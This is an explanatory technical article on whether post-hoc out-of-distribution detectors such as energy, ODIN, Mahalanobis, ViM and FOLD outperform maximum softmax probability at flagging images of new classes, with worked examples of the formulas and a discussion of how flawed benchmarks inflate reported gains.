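# Do post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors beat softmax confidence at recognising new classes?

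## New classes, softmax confidence and the measures of detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For image classifiers, these are usually pictures of new classes, which were absent from the training data. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every picture, because it has no output for "none of these". An OOD detector computes a score for each picture and flags those whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

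The standard training set for such classifiers is ImageNet-1K, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. None of the categories is the flying fox, a large fruit bat. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, show what ResNet-50, a widely used image network, makes of a photograph of one: it predicts "squirrel monkey". Any prediction about the bat would have been wrong, but this one came with a low probability, below the 38% that served as the cut-off, so a detector that did nothing except read the probability would have flagged the picture. (The same photograph has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet category, which makes it a poor test image. Flaws of this sort turn out to matter a good deal.)

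The oldest and simplest out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for deep classifiers uses the highest softmax probability as its score. Hundreds of papers on OOD detection have followed, and many propose a more complex score and report a large gain over the simple one. The question is whether those gains hold for recognising new classes, when the unfamiliar pictures differ from the training pictures in class and little else.

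Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, addresses nearly the same problem as OOD detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference mostly to habit. Open-set researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers treat one dataset as known and use others as unknown.

### From image to probability

A neural classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. The last layer but one produces a long vector of numbers, the penultimate features, here written h. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias b, which gives one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits:

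l = Wᵀh + b

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. For class k out of C classes,

p(y = k | x) = exp(l_k) / [exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C)]

where x is the image and y its class. Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. Logits of 3, 0 and −1 give exactly the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

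*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how information is lost in two steps. The final layer discards any part of the feature vector that its weights map to zero, and softmax then discards the overall size of the logits. Whether the lost information helps to identify new classes is an open question at this point, but these losses explain why later detectors go back to the logits or the features.

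A post-hoc detector is a scoring rule for a classifier that has already been trained. Some rules need a pass over the training images to collect statistics, but none changes the classifier's weights. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) contrasts these rules with specialised training, which alters how the network learns. Retraining a production model can cost too much, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues point out. A post-hoc rule avoids retraining and leaves the classifier's answers on familiar images unchanged. It gives each input x a score s(x), which should be high for familiar inputs. It then accepts x if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and flags it otherwise.

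### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Test images can differ from training images in two ways, and the dispute over detectors depends on distinguishing between them. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines both using a training distribution P_tr and a test distribution P_te.

Semantic shift means that the test images come from new classes. If Y_tr is the set of training labels and Y_te the set of test labels, then Y_tr ∩ Y_te = ∅, and every test label has probability zero under the training distribution.

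Under covariate shift, the images look different but their labels stay valid. Formally, P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x) but P_tr(y | x) = P_te(y | x). For example, the label "dog" is still correct for a blurred photograph or a pencil sketch of a dog.

Semantic shift, like covariate shift, changes the distribution of x, because new classes bring new images. Wang, Vaze and Han give one definition of semantic shift in which P(x) stays fixed and only P(y | x) changes, but no real set of new-class photographs could satisfy it exactly. Their second definition works better. They treat an image as the product of many attributes, some of which determine its category (such as the shape of a bird's beak) and some of which can vary without changing it. Semantic shift is a change in the first group, and covariate shift is a change in the second. In their example, a car's vision system has learned to recognise cars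 by day, so a bicycle is a semantic shift and nightfall is a covariate shift.

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) built every combination of semantic and covariate shift from one dataset, DomainNet, which holds pictures of 345 object classes in several styles. They split the classes into halves A and B and trained a classifier on real photographs of the A classes only. Photographs of the B classes show semantic shift, sketches of the A classes show covariate shift, and sketches of the B classes show both.

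Most test sets in use resemble the sketches from B. The easy way to find pictures of new classes is to borrow another dataset, which comes with its own cameras, framing, resolution and subject matter. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, is often tested on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The digits are new classes, but they also look very different from the training images in colour, texture and layout. Wang, Vaze and Han make the same point about testing ImageNet classifiers on scene photographs from the Places collection. A detector could do well on such a test by responding to the change of source, without using any information about the objects.

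A pure semantic shift may not exist. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". It may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an unfamiliar-looking member of a familiar category. What counts as new therefore depends partly on the boundaries the classifier learned. The realistic aim is to keep covariate shift in the test set small by collecting and photographing the new objects in much the same way as the old ones.

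Researchers also disagree somewhat over whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that a medical system might reasonably reject any scan that differs from its training data, whatever the scan shows. They themselves take the mainstream view that a classifier should handle changes in appearance and that detection is for new classes. Here, "OOD" refers to new classes unless a study defines it otherwise.

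### Maximum softmax probability

The baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this is also the paper that coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". The score is the probability of whichever class the classifier prefers:

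MSP(x) = max_k p(y = k | x)

In the three-class example above, that is 94%. The name is maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

Softmax probabilities are notoriously poor measures of confidence, but they can still be used for detection, which only requires familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so that even meaningless inputs rarely get an even spread over the classes. If familiar images typically scored 99% and noise 91%, a threshold at 95% would still separate them well, although 91% is far too high for noise.

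Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on two tasks. The first was to predict whether the classifier had made a mistake on an ordinary test image, and they measured how well MSP separated the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The second was to distinguish images of the same kind as the training images from images of other kinds. For the CIFAR classifiers, the other images were scene photographs and synthetic noise. For the digit classifier, they included handwritten characters and letters in printed typefaces. Hendrycks and Gimpel also ran both tasks on text and speech.

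The out-of-distribution inputs in the image experiments already mixed semantic with covariate shift. The text experiments came closer to a clean test of recognising new classes: Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and held back the other 5 as unknown. Catching mistakes and catching new classes can also conflict, since a low score on a misclassified dog is a success for the first task but a false alarm for the second. Some researchers now argue that catching mistakes is the better goal, which changes the ranking of detectors considerably.

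### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a bad way to compare detectors. It depends on the threshold, and when new classes are rare, a detector that never flags anything has high accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random in-distribution (ID) input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

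One can work out the AUROC by hand for small samples. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.5. That makes six pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than both OOD images, so four pairs are in the right order. The ID image at 0.6 scores higher than the OOD image at 0.5 but lower than the one at 0.7, which adds a fifth pair. The AUROC is therefore five out of six, or 83%. It depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its logarithm would not change it.

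The other common measure, FPR95, is calculated at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. It is the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it this way, with ID as the positive class. Some papers report the complement, the share of OOD images that the detector rejects at that threshold.

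Papers differ on which class they treat as "positive". Liang and colleagues use ID, as do Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark for the field, uses OOD. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because reversing the sign of the scores and swapping the labels leaves every pair in the same order. It does affect FPR95, as the five images above show if the target is 100% instead of 95% to suit so small a sample. With ID as positive, the threshold must accept all three ID images, so it sits at 0.6. One of the two OOD images, the one at 0.7, is then wrongly accepted, for a false positive rate of 50%. With OOD as positive, the threshold must catch both OOD images, so it flags everything up to 0.7. One of the three ID images is then wrongly flagged, for a false positive rate of 33%.

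The two versions of FPR95 measure different things, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention. The ID-positive version is also more practical, because an engineer can set its threshold with ID images alone. The other version requires a sample of the unknown classes, which is usually unavailable.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common new classes are. If 100 of 10,000 images show new classes, a detector with an ID-positive FPR95 of 50% flags 50 of those 100, along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. About one in eleven flagged images then shows a new class. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew of this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of new-class images. Most later comparisons still rely on AUROC and FPR95.

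### The main test sets

Studies often use the same few image collections. Several of these draw on ImageNet-21K, the much larger parent collection of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-21K's categories follow WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold 60,000 colour images each, only 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes. Either can serve as the training set, with the other as the source of new classes.
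- ImageNet-1K is the usual training set for large-scale work, and its held-out images serve as the ID test set.
- iNaturalist, in the version that OOD researchers use, has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species.
- Textures has 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes.
- OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied photographs that annotators picked one by one from a general collection.
- SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 ImageNet-21K categories, which its makers chose by their distance from the training classes in WordNet.
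- NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", has 5,879 images in 64 classes; Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image for objects from ImageNet-1K.
- ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 ImageNet-21K classes, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky selected by hand to keep covariate shift low.

The last two are still in use: *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both among its test sets.

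Benchmarks often sort such collections into near-OOD, which is hard to detect, and far-OOD, which is easy. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted them by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, count as near-OOD because they also show everyday objects, while digits, textures and scenes count as far-OOD. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 training classes, they found that similarity of meaning no longer clearly separated near from far, so they sorted by how well existing detectors performed on each set. This put SSB-hard and NINCO in near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in far-OOD.

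"Near" in the ImageNet benchmark therefore means difficult for the detectors of the time. The images may also differ from ImageNet-1K in ways other than class. For instance, more than half of NINCO's classes come from wildlife photographs on the iNaturalist website, and only one comes from ImageNet-21K.

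## How the detectors compute their scores

MSP uses only the largest softmax probability, and later detectors mostly differ in what else they use. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) sort 21 post-hoc detectors by whether they use the classifier's outputs, its penultimate features, a mixture of the two, activations from earlier layers, or gradients. The best-known detectors use outputs, penultimate features or both. In the formulas below, h is again the feature vector, l_k is the logit of class k, and C is the number of classes. A higher score means a more familiar input, except where noted.

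### Maximum logit and energy

The smallest possible change to MSP is to skip the softmax and take the largest logit:

MaxLogit(x) = max_k l_k

The energy score uses every logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log [exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C)]

and use −E(x) as the detection score. The expression after the minus sign is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula. It behaves like a smoothed maximum. It always exceeds the largest logit, but by at most log C, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. When one logit is far above the rest, energy and maximum logit are almost the same number.

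Suppose a three-class classifier gives image A the logits (10, 8, 0) and image B the logits (6, 0, 0). For A, the exponentials are about 22,026, 2,981 and 1, which add up to 25,008. MSP is 22,026 divided by 25,008, or 0.88, and the energy score is the logarithm of 25,008, or 10.13. The same steps for B give these results:

| Score | Image A (10, 8, 0) | Image B (6, 0, 0) | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
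| MSP | 0.88 | 0.995 | B |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 6 | A |
| Energy score | 10.13 | 6.00 | A |

B gets the higher MSP because none of its other classes has a logit close to the top one. A gets the higher energy score because two of its classes have high logits. Either ranking could be right. If A shows a husky and the second class is "malamute", the image is familiar and its MSP is lower only because the two breeds look alike. If A shows a new animal that resembles both, MSP has the better ranking.

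A short identity connects the two scores:

log MSP(x) = max_k l_k − log [exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C)]

For A, that is 10 − 10.13 = −0.13, and exp(−0.13) is 0.88 again. Log MSP therefore equals the energy E(x) computed after subtracting the top logit from every logit. Liu and colleagues argue that this subtraction makes MSP a worse detector because it discards useful evidence, since the top logit tends to be higher for familiar images.

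Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from each of A's logits leaves MSP at 0.88 but lowers the energy score from 10.13 to 0.13, far below B's. Softmax discards magnitude only in the sense that it drops the overall level of the logits. It keeps their spread, so doubling A's logits to (20, 16, 0) raises MSP to 0.98.

Only experiments can show whether the discarded level helps to identify new classes, but Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that it does. They argue that training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, so training images should end up with low energy. They also interpret exp(−E(x)) as an unnormalised probability density over images, which would make a high-energy image improbable.

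Scores that depend on the overall level of the logits have a weakness, because the training loss does not fix that level. The usual loss for an image with label y is −log p(y | x), which equals the log-sum-exp of the logits minus l_y, the logit for y. Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms equally, so a network could add 50 to all the logits of any one image without changing the loss. The loss therefore does not force familiar images to have a higher level than new ones, although training may well produce that pattern in practice.

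Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy with two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number from SVHN. The softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, and the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Both methods put the pair in the right order, and AUROC depends only on order, so energy gains no AUROC advantage from this pair, even though the gap between its scores is easier to see.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

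Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax:

s_T(x) = max_k exp(l_k / T) / [exp(l_1 / T) + … + exp(l_C / T)]

Temperature scaling divides all of an image's logits by the same positive number, T, before the softmax. With T = 1 the score is MSP, and a larger T makes the probabilities more even. Engineers usually use temperature scaling for calibration, choosing T on labelled ID images so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The classifier's answer stays the same because the division preserves the order of the logits within each image.

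However, changing T can change the order of images. A third image, with logits (5, 0, 0), scores 0.987 at T = 1, while A scores 0.88 and so looks less familiar. At T = 10 the third image scores 0.452 and A scores 0.457, so A looks slightly more familiar. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, remark that monotone transformations of the logits should leave the AUROC of MSP unaffected. This is true of temperature scaling with two classes, because MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits, but the example shows that it fails with three.

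ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. Their account of the temperature step uses two averages over the classes other than the top one. U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and each other logit, and U₂ is the average squared gap. For large T, the score varies roughly as

(U₁ − U₂ / 2T) / T

Familiar images tend to have a large U₁, which raises the score, but also a large U₂ for a given U₁, which lowers it. For example, a CIFAR-10 dog has a "dog" logit only a little above "cat" but far above "truck", so its gaps are uneven. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term until the average gap alone determines the ranking. At T = 1, the second-highest logit has most of the influence on MSP. Liang and colleagues found that raising T beyond about 100 made little further difference.

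ODIN then changes the input:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log s_T(x))

The detector runs the image through the network, works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the top probability, and shifts every value by ε in that direction. It then runs the altered image through the network and uses the new s_T as its score. To first order, the log-score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang and colleagues observed larger gradients on familiar images than on most unfamiliar ones, so the same small shift raises the scores of familiar images more.

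ODIN has two settings, the temperature T and the perturbation size ε. Liang and colleagues tried ten values of T from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They chose among the 210 combinations using 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, so the detector was tuned on the same kind of unfamiliar image it was tested on. However, they reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning appeared unimportant.

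*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that later researchers attributed most of the improvement to the temperature. A high temperature makes the score behave less like a probability and more like a logit, and the maximum logit was one attempt to use the logits directly.

### GEN and LogitGap

GEN, short for generalised entropy, stays with the softmax probabilities but looks below the top one. Liu, Lochman and Zach designed it for cases where the classifier is a commercial black box and its training data are confidential. The detector sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, p₍₁₎ ≥ p₍₂₎ ≥ …, and computes

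GEN(x) = −Σ_{j=1}^{M} p₍ⱼ₎^γ (1 − p₍ⱼ₎)^γ

with γ between 0 and 1. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class scores zero, and any departure from that makes the score negative.

GEN can separate images that have the same MSP. For example, the predictions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) both have an MSP of 0.9. With γ = 0.1, the default in DEEL's software guide *Generalized Entropy*, their GEN scores are −1.57 and −2.26, so the second prediction, which has two rival classes, looks less familiar. GEN still can't recover the overall level of the logits. It gives −1.96 for image A and −1.68 for image B, the same ranking as MSP.

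A small γ makes the score very sensitive to tiny probabilities. A class with a probability of one in a million contributes about 0.25 to the sum, while a class at 10% contributes only 0.79. With 1,000 classes, hundreds of negligible probabilities could outweigh the few that matter, so GEN keeps only the M largest. Sign conventions also differ, which can cause errors when comparing software. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) negates the sum to get a confidence score, as above, while DEEL leaves it positive, so a higher value means a less familiar input.

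LogitGap, a rule from 2025, works with the logits directly. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines it as the average gap between the largest logit and the next N − 1:

LogitGap(x) = [(l₍₁₎ − l₍₂₎) + … + (l₍₁₎ − l₍N₎)] / (N − 1)

When N covers all the classes, this equals ODIN's U₁. Images A and B then tie, since A's gaps of 2 and 10 average 6 and both of B's gaps are 6. With N = 2, only the closest rival counts, so B scores 6 and A scores 2. The choice of N therefore matters a good deal. In the original paper, N is chosen using at most 100 ID images and a set of artificial outliers, made by interpolating between the features of ID images and adding noise.

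The tie helps to explain what the maximum logit adds. For any image,

max_k l_k = average logit + [(C − 1) / C] · U₁

A's average logit is 6 and B's is 2, while the second term is 4 for both, so A scores higher under the maximum logit only because its average is higher. However, the LogitGap paper reports that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits, and shows this for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Where that holds, the maximum logit ranks images almost exactly as the average gap does, and the average gap depends only on differences between logits, which softmax preserves. The gains from using logits instead of softmax confidence could then come less from recovering the lost magnitude than from weighing the rival classes differently.

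The LogitGap paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the rule accepts no more OOD images than a softmax score does. The proof requires a softmax temperature above 2(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, so the guarantee does not cover ordinary MSP, which uses a temperature of 1.

### Distances between features

Softmax only compares the classes' scores with one another, so an image unlike anything in the training set can still get a probability near 100% for "dog" if it lies far on the dog side of the boundaries with the other classes. Feature-based detectors instead measure how far the image's feature vector is from those of the training images.

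The Mahalanobis detector summarises each class by its mean feature vector μ_k and computes one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. Its score is

Maha(x) = max_k −(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by how much the training features vary along it. Suppose the features have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another. A displacement of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 9 in the second, because a displacement that large is common in the first direction and unusual in the second. Liu and colleagues point out in the energy paper that the Mahalanobis detector, as first published, also required tuning settings and training a small classifier.

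The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for variation that has nothing to do with class. Write d_k(x) for the squared distance to class k, and d₀(x) for the squared distance to a single background distribution fitted to all the training features without regard to their labels. The score is

RelMaha(x) = max_k −[d_k(x) − d₀(x)]

If odd lighting adds 20 to every class distance and 20 to the background distance, the two cancel. The plain version would have scored the same picture as much less familiar. This correction is useful in principle for new-class detection, which aims to ignore changes in appearance that don't change the class.

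The k-nearest-neighbours detector, or kNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It divides each feature vector by its length, giving z = h / ‖h‖, and stores the results for the training images. The score for a new image is

kNN(x) = −‖z − z₍k₎‖

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored vector (k counts neighbours here, not classes). A familiar image should have many training images nearby. Dividing by the length removes the magnitude of the features, so kNN throws away information of the very sort that energy was meant to recover.

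Liu, Lochman and Zach argue that features should add little to a rule based on outputs alone. They cite neural collapse, the tendency of features to cluster tightly around their class means late in training. If the collapse were complete, the logits would contain nearly everything the penultimate features do. But neural collapse describes images from known classes, and images from a new class might lie elsewhere in feature space.

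### ViM and other mixtures

ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds a distance in feature space to the energy score. It first finds the principal space, the directions along which the training features vary most. It then takes the part of h outside this space, the residual h_⊥. Familiar images should have a short residual, because the principal space covers most of their variation.

The detector turns the length of the residual into an extra logit, α‖h_⊥‖, for an imaginary class meaning "none of these". It applies softmax to all C + 1 logits and treats the probability of the imaginary class as evidence that the image is new. An equivalent score, with higher values for familiar images, is

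ViM(x) = log [exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C)] − α‖h_⊥‖

The constant α puts the two parts on the same scale. It is the average top logit divided by the average residual length, both over training images.

Suppose α‖h_⊥‖ is 5 for image A and 0.5 for image B. A's score falls from 10.13 to 5.13, and B's falls from 6.00 to 5.50. ViM therefore ranks B as more familiar, although energy ranks A first. A has the higher energy score because two classes respond strongly to it, but ViM subtracts more from A because its features are less like those of the training set.

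GradNorm mixes features and outputs in another way. It starts from the gradients of a loss in the final layer, but Liu, Lochman and Zach show its score as a simple product:

GradNorm(x) = (|p_1 − 1/C| + … + |p_C − 1/C|) · ‖h‖₁

The first factor measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread, and the second is the sum of the absolute feature values. Confident predictions and large feature vectors both raise the score. Other combinations are easy to build, such as ViM with GEN in place of its energy term.

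### Editing the activations

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the feature vector before the final layer, then compute a score, usually energy, from the new logits. The classifier can keep its original prediction by classifying with the unedited features.

ReAct caps every feature at a constant c:

h̃_i = min(h_i, c)

The method caps activations at a value c because unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few abnormally large ones, which inflate the logits. For example, if a class's logit is the sum of three features, an unfamiliar image with features (1, 1, 9) gets a logit of 11, and a familiar one with features (2, 3, 2) gets 7. Capping each feature at 3 lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 5 and leaves the familiar one's at 7. The engineer sets c from the activations of in-distribution images, typically at a high percentile.

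ASH, short for activation shaping, removes the smallest activations in an image, often most of them. In its best-known version it then multiplies the survivors by

exp(sum of activations before pruning / sum after pruning)

Pruning the lower half of the features (6, 3, 1, 0) leaves (6, 3, 0, 0). The features sum to 10 before pruning and 9 after, so the scaling factor is exp(10/9), about 3.0, and the features become roughly (18, 9, 0, 0).

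SCALE computes the same kind of factor but skips the pruning and multiplies all the activations by the factor, so the example becomes about (18, 9, 3, 0). An image with features (3, 3, 2, 2) has the same total of 10, but its top half adds up to only 6, so its factor is exp(10/6), or about 5.3. SCALE therefore boosts images more when their activation is spread over many features, which can help only if familiar images tend to have larger factors. That depends on how the classifier uses its features, so it may not hold for a classifier trained differently.

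### Curvature

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) propose a rule based on how sharply the energy function curves around an image. They first measured the curvature of the training loss with respect to the network's weights and found that it was higher for OOD images. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD images had about 1.7 times the total curvature of the ID images.

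Computing that curvature for every input would be very expensive, so their detector, FOLD, uses a cheaper substitute. It takes the log-sum-exp of the logits as a function of the features and computes the trace of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Because the final layer is linear, this reduces to

FOLD(x) = Σ_k p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖²

where w_k is the final layer's weight vector for class k, and w̄ is the average of these vectors weighted by the predicted probabilities p_k. A higher value here means a less familiar image.

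The formula measures how different the plausible classes are from one another. Suppose a classifier divides its probability evenly between "husky" and "malamute", whose weight vectors are 1 unit apart. The FOLD score is 0.25. For an even split between "husky" and "teapot", with vectors 3 units apart, the score is 2.25. MSP is 50% in both cases. Classifiers often split probability between similar classes on familiar images, so it makes sense to count those splits less heavily.

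A feature vector h with a large norm pushes the softmax confidence towards 100% and the curvature towards zero, whatever the image shows. To counter this, FOLD first divides h by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, which acts as a separate temperature for each image. Park and colleagues found that values near 1 suited CIFAR and values around 0.2 suited ImageNet. Their automatic version, AutoFOLD, chooses α without OOD images. It creates stand-ins for them by taking labelled ID images and setting the logit of the correct class to minus infinity, which gives that class zero probability. It then picks the α that best separates the originals from the stand-ins.

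### Data and running costs

The detectors make quite different demands on whoever has to install them:

| Detector | Training or other ID images | Settings | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | None | None | Almost none |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled ID images to fit T | T | Almost none |
| ODIN | None | T and ε | One backward pass and a second forward pass |
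| GEN | None | γ and M | Almost none |
| LogitGap | Up to 100 ID images | N | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis | Labelled training set | None in the basic forms | One distance per class |
| kNN | Stored training features | k | A search through the stored features |
| ViM | Training features, no labels | Size of the principal space | One projection |
| ReAct | ID activations to set the cap | Percentile for the cap | Final layer again |
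| ASH, SCALE | None | Percentile | Final layer again |
| FOLD | None, or labelled ID images for AutoFOLD | α | Final layer again and a weighted sum |

OOD images are used to choose the detectors' settings, but do not appear in the formulas themselves. Liu, Lochman and Zach state that ODIN's temperature needs OOD samples for tuning, and Park and colleagues describe tuning on OOD validation images as the conventional practice for detectors with settings. Zhang and colleagues provide such images in OpenOOD v1.5: 1,000 from 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes for the CIFAR benchmarks, and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues tune on a mixture of ID and OOD images. An engineer can use the published defaults instead, but someone had to choose those too. Energy, maximum logit and MSP need no OOD images for tuning, while LogitGap and AutoFOLD try to avoid needing them by using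 artificial outliers.

The detectors also vary widely in how long they take to set up and run. Park and colleagues timed detectors for ImageNet-1K on a single A100 graphics processor. Relative Mahalanobis and kNN were slow both to set up and to run, whereas ViM was slow mainly to set up. FOLD took about as long as an ordinary pass through the network. The timings exclude the tuning of settings, which would add time for several of FOLD's competitors. Memory use can also be high. Storing the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images for kNN takes about 10 gigabytes, at 2,048 features per image and four bytes per number.

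A company that rents a classifier through an online service may receive only the probabilities, which limits the detectors it can use. MSP and GEN need only these. Temperature scaling and LogitGap also work if the service doesn't round small probabilities to zero, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. Energy and maximum logit can't be computed, because softmax removes a constant that can't be recovered from the probabilities.

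## Why older test sets exaggerate the gains

The early papers on post-hoc detectors reported large improvements over MSP. In 2017, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a common image network of the time, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on Tiny ImageNet. MSP had an FPR95 of 34.7%, compared with 4.3% for ODIN. In 2020, Liu, Owens and colleagues reported that the energy score lowered another CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six test sets by 18 percentage points compared with MSP.

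Other researchers have reproduced the direction of such results. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of training and test datasets, with the same ResNet-34 architecture and a standardised training procedure. They used no OOD images to choose the settings. ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and so did Mahalanobis. If each pair were a fair coin toss, 14 or more wins would turn up about once in 500 attempts. (The pairs share training sets, so they aren't really independent, but luck is still a poor explanation.)

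So the detectors do separate those datasets better than MSP does, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising new classes and how much from covariate shift.

### Test images that are too easy

The digits, textures and scenes that Zhang and colleagues count as far-OOD for CIFAR also differ from it in low-level statistics such as brightness, contrast and edge density, which a program can measure without recognising any object. For example, MNIST consists of handwritten digits in white on a black background. Counting black pixels would separate MNIST from CIFAR's colour photographs almost perfectly, but it would be useless for telling a camel from a horse.

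Common detectors use logits and features that respond to colour and texture as well as shape, so cues such as the number of black pixels can affect the score indirectly, even though no common detector counts them. This is an inference from how the networks work. A high AUROC on MNIST is equally compatible with reliance on these cues and with real sensitivity to new classes, so MNIST is a poor way to distinguish the two.

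Resizing can add another cue. CIFAR images are so small that testers have to crop or shrink ordinary photographs to match them. Two common test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, are shrunken copies of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and of Tiny ImageNet. The traces that shrinking leaves depend on the method. If a picture consists of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, averaging every block of eight pixels gives an even grey, while keeping only every eighth pixel gives solid black or solid white, depending on where the count starts. In an ordinary photograph, the second method turns railings and fur into jagged speckle, an effect known as aliasing.

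If the training images were shrunk with a smoother method than the test images, a detector can identify the test images by their speckle alone, regardless of what they depict. A gain on such a set could come partly from detecting how the images were resized. This argument doesn't show how much, if at all, any particular detector benefited. Zhang and colleagues include neither LSUN-R nor TIN-R in the CIFAR benchmarks of OpenOOD v1.5.

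ImageNet classifiers take larger pictures, but their older test sets have a related weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that iNaturalist, Textures and the scene collection SUN each come from a very specific domain. A detector can do well on the iNaturalist plants just by responding to foliage, so good results there are weak evidence that it would recognise an unfamiliar kitchen tool as new.

With strong networks, good detectors also make so few errors on the plant set that it can hardly separate them. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of image network, trained on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet-1K. On a sample of the plants, MSP had an FPR95 of 15.2% and Mahalanobis 2.0%. Three years later, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) applied 21 post-hoc detectors to EVA02-L, a stronger transformer, and the best accepted only 1.2% of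 the plants.

On an easy test set, a modest improvement in AUROC can produce a dramatic drop in FPR95. Suppose the scores of ID and OOD images follow two bell curves of equal width. If a new detector raises the AUROC from 95% to 98%, FPR95 falls from about 25% to about 10%. If it raises the AUROC from 70% to 73%, also 3 points, FPR95 falls only from about 82% to about 78%.

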